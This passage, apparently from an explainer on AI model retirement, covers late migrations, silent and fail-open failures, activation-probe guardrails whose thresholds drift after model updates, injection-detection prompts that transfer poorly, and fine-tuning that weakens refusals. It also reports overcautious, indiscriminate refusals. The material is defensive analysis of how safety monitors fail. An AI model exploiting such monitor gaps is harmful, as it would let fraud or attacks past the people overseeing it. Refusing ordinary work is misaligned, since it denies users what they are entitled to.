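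They object to where the models come from, and that objection would apply equally to a model released yesterday. But the warning about removal holds for any open-weight model that companies have built into their products. No provider will send them a notice or turn the model off, so each company has to find out where it uses the model, then pay for the replacement and testing itself. The retailer might not know it has such a model if a supplier included one in its fraud filter or warehouse software.

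## What happened to applications when models were shut down

When a provider switches off a hosted model, every application that still calls it has to change or stop working. The effect on security depends partly on when and how carefully the owners make the change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied this in open-source software, where each code change and its date are public.

### Finding the migrations

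Programmers use the website GitHub to store and share code. Each saved change, called a *commit*, has a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages that named a retired model or service together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, dated from 2024 to September 2026.

Kim then compared the commits with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published. Of the 22,555 commits, 5,139 seemed to move an application away from a retiring model, and 3,933 of those involved models that had already been shut down.

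A commit message can name a model even when the commit doesn't move an application away from it, so two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the 5,139 commits. These included 50 from before and 50 from after each provider's shutdown date. The researchers agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the commits to be real migrations. Many of the rest updated documentation or a list of available models, or moved an application to the retiring model.

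Commits found before a shutdown were more likely to be false matches than those found after it, so a simple count would understate the share of migrations that were late. Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds 100 commits before a shutdown and 200 after it, so 67% appear late. If half of the early commits and 80% of the late ones are real migrations, there are 50 early migrations and 160 late ones, and the true late share is 76%. Kim reweighted the results this way, using separate rates for each provider, which raised the late share from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

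### How many late migrations were repairs

The paper's abstract describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing, but the researchers labelled only 40% of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a live service. They labelled 45% as planned changes whose messages mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Some owners may have stopped using the model earlier and removed its name later, while others may have fixed a fault without mentioning it. If the 40% holds for all late migrations, about a third of all migrations repaired something that had already broken.

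The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late migrations, 9% came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Such delays would mean a long outage for an application in daily use, but some of these projects may have had no users at the time.

Popular projects migrated late about as often as obscure ones. After Kim removed projects that mainly list or route to models, about 82% of migrations were late both in projects with no stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and in those with at least 100. In the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and the same share afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

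This study wouldn't include the retailer's private code, and businesses may behave differently. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. Its owner has to replace a retiring model about every 12 months and has developed a procedure for choosing and testing the new one. A company like this probably misses fewer deadlines than a typical GitHub project, but nobody appears to have measured how often businesses miss them.

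### Whether longer notice helps

The table shows how many migrations were late for each retirement with at least 20 commits and a known notice period. The figures do not include Kim's correction for false matches. The Assistants API is an OpenAI service for building AI assistants, not a model.

| Model or service | Notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 days | 84% |
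| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 days | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 days | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 days | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 13% |

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late migration change with the length of notice. After reweighting, multiplying the notice by about 2.7 reduced the odds by roughly three quarters. If 90% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, this estimate implies that about 66% would be late with six months' notice and 44% with a year's.

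The estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. The five OpenAI retirements with roughly six to eight months' notice had a combined late share of 78%, not far below the 86% for Anthropic's retirements, which had much shorter notice. Without the Assistants API, the rank correlation between notice and lateness in the table is about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance with eleven retirements.

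Moving away from the Assistants API also means rewriting part of an application, while changing a model may only mean changing a name, so developers leaving the API have more reason to plan ahead. They also had more warning than the table shows, because OpenAI said in March 2025, five months before the formal notice, that it planned to close the service in 2026.

The 13% will probably rise too. OpenAI closed the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim's data ends. If only 27% of its late migrations had happened by then, the same share as in the whole study, the final figure would be about 36%, still the lowest in the table.

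The two companies' customers may also differ. Anthropic gave every notice shorter than four months and OpenAI gave every longer one, so the data can't fully separate the effect of notice length from the effect of the provider. Among Anthropic's retirements, the one with the longest notice had the highest late share.

Postponing a shutdown date may have little effect on when developers migrate. In early March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, developers made 23 to 29 commits a week moving away from the model, with no rush around either date. By contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their earlier weekly rate in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns. Kim notes that Google may also have switched its model off gradually.

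Kim recommends longer notice because it gives customers more time to move before their applications fail. But longer notice also keeps an old model available to attackers for longer. If the retailer's snapshot has a known weakness, a year's notice gives fraudsters about ten more months to use it than a 60-day notice would. A provider can limit this by closing the model to new customers early. OpenAI did so with GPT-4-32K in June 2024, eleven days after giving a year's notice, but applications that already used the model remained exposed.

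The late migrations show that a shutdown gets people to switch models even if they ignored the announcement. If providers had only advised customers to upgrade, many of these projects would probably still be using the old models.

### How applications failed

In the simplest failures, the provider returned an error and a feature stopped working. One developer reported that an application could still find people to contact but failed every time it tried to draft a message.

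Other applications caught the error and hid it by returning something else, such as an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. The researchers found these *silent failures* in 14 of 180 real migrations, or 8%. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

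Some applications failed again after the developer entered the new model's name, because the new model didn't accept settings that the old one had. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. About 7.5% of the commits mentioned changes to settings like this.

Naming a dated snapshot, as the retailer did, was the stated cause of trouble in only 6 of the 118 real migrations on which the two researchers agreed. They agreed less often on this question than on the others.

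### How much code had to change

The work of migrating varied greatly with the type of application. The table gives medians from the 3,931 migrations for which Kim could obtain the changed files.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the replies | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that can use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
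| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most work because extra training on the old model can't simply be transferred to a new one. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations and may include unrelated changes that developers made in the same commits. Among migrations the researchers confirmed as real, the median change was 7 lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other types. Owners of the more complicated applications were late nearly as often as other owners.

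In 94% of cases, developers edited the program itself rather than just a settings file or documentation. In 26%, they had to change the model's name in three or more files. If the retailer keeps the name in one setting, it can at least switch quickly once it has tested the replacement.

Some applications already had a layer of software for switching between models or providers. Migrations with such a layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for those without one, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one. The published medians therefore don't show that the layer makes the fix smaller, as Kim concludes. Migrations were late about as often with a layer (70%) as without one (72%).

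Most developers stayed with the provider that had retired their model. Of the migrations that named a new model, 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second one. Most customers therefore move to the same company's newer models when a model is retired, whether or not those models resist attacks better than a competitor's.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down many models six months later, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Kim calls this the largest deprecation notice so far.

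OpenAI switched the models off on 23 October, as *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming retirements. Its changelog entry for 23 October describes a new scheduling feature and doesn't mention the shutdown.

OpenAI's original email notice contained mistakes that made it harder to follow. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the email and corrects one entry, an embedding model (often used for document search) that OpenAI was not retiring. Someone in the thread also pointed out that the email listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` without the snapshot it pointed to, and included a GPT-4 version that OpenAI had already shut down in March. OpenAI's published list later named the missing snapshot.

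Customers with fine-tuned models had the hardest time. OpenAI also removed fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. When it announced the retirement of GPT-3.5's June 2023 snapshot, OpenAI said customers could keep using models they had fine-tuned from that snapshot. It now retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from.

OpenAI's recommended replacements didn't always last long. In August, OpenAI suggested GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. On 1 October, it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down on 1 April 2027, just over five months after the model it was meant to replace.

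Training a new custom model was also difficult. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer wrote that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. But OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in January 2027, and says it will retire their fine-tuned versions too. A customer that had retrained on GPT-4.1 mini to keep its application working would have to move again in less than three months. From 6 January, even existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform.

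Microsoft's extra time for fine-tuned models also covers GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Its customers can keep using their fine-tuned versions for a year after training on these models ends. To get that time, an OpenAI customer would have to take its training data to Microsoft and train the model again.

Nobody appears to have counted how many applications failed on 23 October, and Kim's study ended before then. When OpenAI previously gave about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were late. Many owners therefore probably migrated after the shutdown or still haven't.

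The retailer can avoid this without relying on emails, because OpenAI now publishes a machine-readable shutdown date for each model. Kim recommends an automatic check that blocks the release of an application when one of its models is close to retirement. The retailer could run the same check every night on applications it has already released, including those from suppliers, where the model's name may be hidden in a settings page.

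### Untested replacements and failed checks

Few of the commits showed signs of testing. In 4.5% of them, the message mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that existing features still work. About 11% of the commits added a line of test or evaluation code, and 16% of the migrations changed a test file. These figures suggest that few developers wrote new tests when they switched models. They don't show how many replacements went live unchecked, because developers may have tried the new model by hand or used tests they already had.

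Customers who moved late had usually also lost the chance to send the same typical requests to both models, as OpenAI advises doing before a switch. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where some customers kept their tests, to become read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November.

A new model's average score could hide important changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but on 8.3% of those questions GPT-5.5's success rate was reliably lower, by at least 20 points.

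The average score on the same test fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu scored answers more leniently, so nearly all of the drop came from small departures from the required format. Such departures can still break an application, as the formatting marks in GPT-4's code did in 2023.

Xu and Wu didn't test resistance to attack, but the same thing could happen with it. A new model might answer customers' questions better on average and still accept one kind of false claim that the old model rejected.

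Kim measured whether applications kept working, not whether attackers broke into them. There appears to be no public report of a security breach caused by a rushed migration or a silent failure after a model's retirement. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such breaches don't happen, because a company that paid false refunds while its fraud check was down might never discover the connection, or might not publish it if it did.

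For the retailer, a visible failure would be costly but fairly safe, because the agent can't approve false refunds without its model. A hidden failure in the fraud check could be much worse, because if the software treats an error as "no fraud found", every claim will pass until somebody notices. Engineers call this *failing open*. A system that *fails closed* would hold the claims for staff to review.

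Providers also retire safety filters. OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models in October 2025. Mistral, a French AI company, has deprecated a version of its custom guardrails that runs on a 2024 moderation model. Mistral's example configuration turns on a setting called "block on error", which presumably stops a request if the check itself fails.

The retailer can test how its system would handle a shutdown before one happens. In a test copy of the application, it can replace the fraud-checking model's name with one that doesn't exist, submit a false claim, and see whether the refund goes through.

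## Safeguards that fail when the model beneath them is replaced

A replacement model can run without errors and still leave an application less protected. The retailer may have adjusted a guardrail, a set of instructions and perhaps some extra training until they all worked with its old snapshot, and any of them may work differently with the new one. Guardrails also become less effective as attacks change, but these failures can start on the day of the switch, even if the customers and attackers stay the same.

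### Probes that read a model's activations

Many guardrails read only text. A *guardrail probe* instead reads the main model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here each z is a rescaled activation, and each w is the weight the probe gives it. The probe flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold, T. The probe's developer sets the weights by training it on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

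Probes need little extra compute because the main model has already done most of the computing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic uses a probe with Claude Opus 5 to read the activations on every request.

A text guardrail processes the same words whichever model it is used with, but a probe processes a model's internal activations, so it depends on how that particular model represents the words. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run, and somebody will notice. If the number is the same, the probe still produces scores, but a given score may no longer mean what it did.

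Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how well probes work after the underlying model is updated, using 16 public updates to open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the earlier version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then used the same probe and threshold on the newer version. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total.

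In ten of the 18 cells, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B went from its base model to the version trained to follow instructions. At 10,000 harmless messages a day, the retailer would wrongly block about 1,500 instead of about 100. The probe also caught more harmful prompts in all ten cells, so the immediate harm would be to genuine customers. The retailer might then turn the guardrail off to stop the complaints.

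In one case, the probe caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before an update to Mistral's instruction-following model and 36.5% after it. The retailer would find this harder to notice, because it would see fewer blocked customers and might think the guardrail had improved.

Eight of the ten large rises came from the first phase of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-following versions. A company whose model is about to be retired usually moves from one finished release to another. Only four of the 16 updates were of that kind:

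| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times as many | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, 8B Instruct | 2.3 times as many | 77.3% to 83.9% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B Instruct | About the same | 74.3% to 69.7% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times as many | 73.2% to 74.1% |

Two of the four updates crossed the study's twofold limit, in opposite directions. The result can also depend on where the probe reads the model's activations. Shire and Kim normally averaged them over the user's message, but when they read them at the last position of the prompt instead, the Llama update made the probe more permissive rather than stricter. An ordinary new release can therefore disrupt a probe, though four updates to small models are not enough to show how often this happens with large commercial ones.

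### Why the usual quality measure missed the change

Researchers often judge a detector by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

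Suppose a probe has a threshold of 7 and gives these invented scores:

- Ten harmless prompts: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8
- Five harmful prompts: 6, 7, 9, 9, 10

The harmful prompt scores higher in 48 of the 50 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.96. Suppose an update raises or lowers every score by 3 while the threshold stays at 7.

| Scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
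|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 |
| All 3 points higher | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 |
| All 3 points lower | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 0.96 |

The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the guardrail blocks four times as many harmless prompts when the scores are higher, and misses most of the harmful prompts when they are lower.

Similarly, in the real tests, AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, even when false alarms rose fifteenfold. The real updates changed the spread of the scores as well as shifting them. In the second phase, a calculation that allowed for both came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false alarms in about 90% of cases, compared with 73% for one that allowed only for the shift.

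In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) judged frozen probes mainly by AUROC, counting a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a score below 0.70 as a failure. By those standards, none of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had become stale.

Duan's measure does detect a different problem, in which the probe becomes worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. This often happened after fine-tuning, when 43% to 54% of the probes had a large drop, depending on the method. It rarely happened when Duan stored a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Probes for personal information were affected most. A company therefore needs to check both the ranking and the threshold.

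*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar split in models trained to imitate other models. Probes from the original models still ranked prompts well, but Shire and Kim point out that the probes also flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim repaired the probe by adjusting its threshold and keeping its weights. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of them. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine first-phase cells. The repair needed no new labels because people had already identified the prompts as harmless. These prompts determine the threshold, so whoever runs the probe needs to protect them from tampering.

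The stored prompts should also resemble the messages the guardrail handles now. If the retailer saved only English messages and now sells in France, the new threshold could be wrong for its French customers.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The company therefore also needs labelled harmful prompts to check whether the reset probe still catches enough of them.

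The stored harmless prompts can also show whether a reset is needed. Shire and Kim tested this on probes at many layers of the models. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold identified about 94% of the probes whose false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified about 2%.

The provider of a hosted model has to maintain any probe, but the retailer may have thresholds of its own. For example, its agent might give each refund claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and staff might review every claim above 70. A new model could rank the claims just as well but give them all lower scores, so fewer false claims would reach the staff. The retailer can guard against this by scoring past claims with the new model and choosing a new threshold.

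### Instructions written for the old model

The retailer's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, may also need changing. *AEGIS* (2025) describes an automated way to improve a prompt that tells a model how to detect prompt injection. With the finished prompt, GPT-4.1 mini, the model used to develop it, caught 84% of attacks. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98%, but GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4.1 mini, caught only 15%. The 98% result needs a matching test on harmless messages, because a model that flagged everything would also catch every attack.

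Models also differ in how much their safety depends on the system prompt. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared how safely six models used tools under different prompts. GPT-5.2 was safe in 16% of cases when the prompt encouraged tool use and 73% when it stressed safety. For a Claude model, the range was 74% to 95%. A company that switched from the Claude model to GPT-5.2 might find that prompt wording it had hardly thought about now made a large difference to safety.

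Adding more safety instructions may not be enough. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), such instructions gave the stronger models little or inconsistent benefit, while a separate guardrail raised the scores of all six models tested by a modest 2.8 to 7.7 points.

Providers also advise customers to revise old prompts, mostly to get better results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns against carrying over every instruction, because older models needed more detailed directions. This is sensible, but a long prompt may mix security rules with directions about style, and someone shortening the retailer's prompt could delete the line that tells the agent to check who placed an order. Rules such as the refund limit belong in the payment software, where they apply whichever model is running.

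Some instructions written for the previous model can cause failures in its replacement. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to explain its internal reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal. The retailer might have included such an instruction so that staff could review refund decisions. If its software passes refused requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the retailer may not have tested would make some of those decisions.

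A request can also succeed but return no answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, an instruction to answer without deliberating usually works on Claude Fable 5.1 but doesn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. If the application sets a low limit on response length, the model can use it all on thinking and return no text. A fraud check that approves claims when it gets no answer would then approve the claim.

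*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that a company called Tursio took a couple of months to revise its prompts the first time it changed models, about as long as the notice Anthropic now gives before retiring a model. Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks by running a fixed set of tests, correcting the prompts that failed and rerunning the tests until they all passed.

### Refusals that change in both directions

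A new model may refuse more requests without becoming better at recognising harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology questions in matched sets of three. The questions in each set asked for the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target ranged from a harmless human protein to a dangerous toxin. This showed whether a model was reacting to the danger or just to the subject.

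Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions on one measure of how well a model tells dangerous questions from harmless ones, and it was no better at detecting the dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 did best on this measure but ranked seventh in how often it refused, so a company that chose a model by counting refusals would have passed over it.

Whether a replacement model will refuse more or less often is hard to predict. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a model family than between families. Staying with the same family may therefore make large surprises less likely, but the results for Opus 4.7 show that it doesn't rule them out.

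The retailer could build similar sets from its own records, pairing a genuine refund claim with a false one that differs in a single important fact. As with its other tests, one run per claim isn't enough. Xu and Wu cite measurements on open-weight models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. The retailer may have no shortcut to this testing. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily computed warning signs that a new version would get a particular question wrong after the old one got it right, and found none that worked everywhere.

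### Fine-tuning again on a new base

When a company repeats its fine-tuning on a replacement model, even harmless training data can weaken the new model's refusals, and the same data can affect models very differently. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects by fine-tuning four small open-weight models on ordinary data. The table shows each model's average refusal rate on seven safety tests before fine-tuning, and the change in percentage points after each of three kinds of training.

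| Model | Refusals before | After maths | After code | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Training on code hardly affected Qwen3 but left Llama 3.2 refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. A company that moved from Qwen3 to Llama 3.2 could use the same training data and lose most of its protection. Refusals fell in 15 of 16 cases, including the medical and legal training that Seth and colleagues tried only on the Llama models.

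*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent effect in 235 fine-tuned versions of four other models. Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which could have been due to chance, and only Gemma had a significant decline. Mistral's results varied most. The two studies used different data and training settings, but both found that the effect depended heavily on the starting model.

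Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety results varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Seth and colleagues ran each case only once, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little.

A general safety test can miss the loss of safety that matters to a particular business. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess credit risk using 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to produce unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 67% to 96%. The general test hadn't revealed the high rate before fine-tuning either.

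Developers can restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning, but they need to check what else changes. One repair raised Llama 3.2's refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above its rate before fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues caution that their average doesn't separate sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones. Another repair method reduced a model's score on a maths test to zero.

Safety training can also shift a probe's false-positive rate away from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on safety data and, separately, on general instructions. The safety data moved the rate more than five times as far from its target as the general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer who resets the probe's threshold and then trains the model to repair its refusals may therefore have to reset the threshold again.

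### Checks before a replacement goes live

The retailer should start these checks while the old snapshot is still running, because changes to the training or the system prompt can alter the scores that a threshold depends on. Most of the open-source projects Kim studied failed to do this.

1. If the model needs fine-tuning, do that first. Compare its refusals before and after, using harmful requests from the retailer's own business as well as a general test. The credit-risk model passed most of the general test while making unfair decisions more often.
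2. Revise the system prompt and test its security instructions on the new model. The injection-detection prompt that caught 84% of attacks on one model caught 15% on another.
3. Submit matched genuine and false claims several times each, and compare the results claim by claim. Claude Opus 4.7 became worse at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, which a count of refusals wouldn't reveal.
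4. Run stored harmless messages through the finished system and reset any threshold that has moved. Then test it on known attacks, because a correct false-positive rate doesn't guarantee good detection.
5. Repeat the shutdown test on the fraud check, with a refusal and then a blank reply in place of the error. Either can follow from an instruction that worked on the old model.
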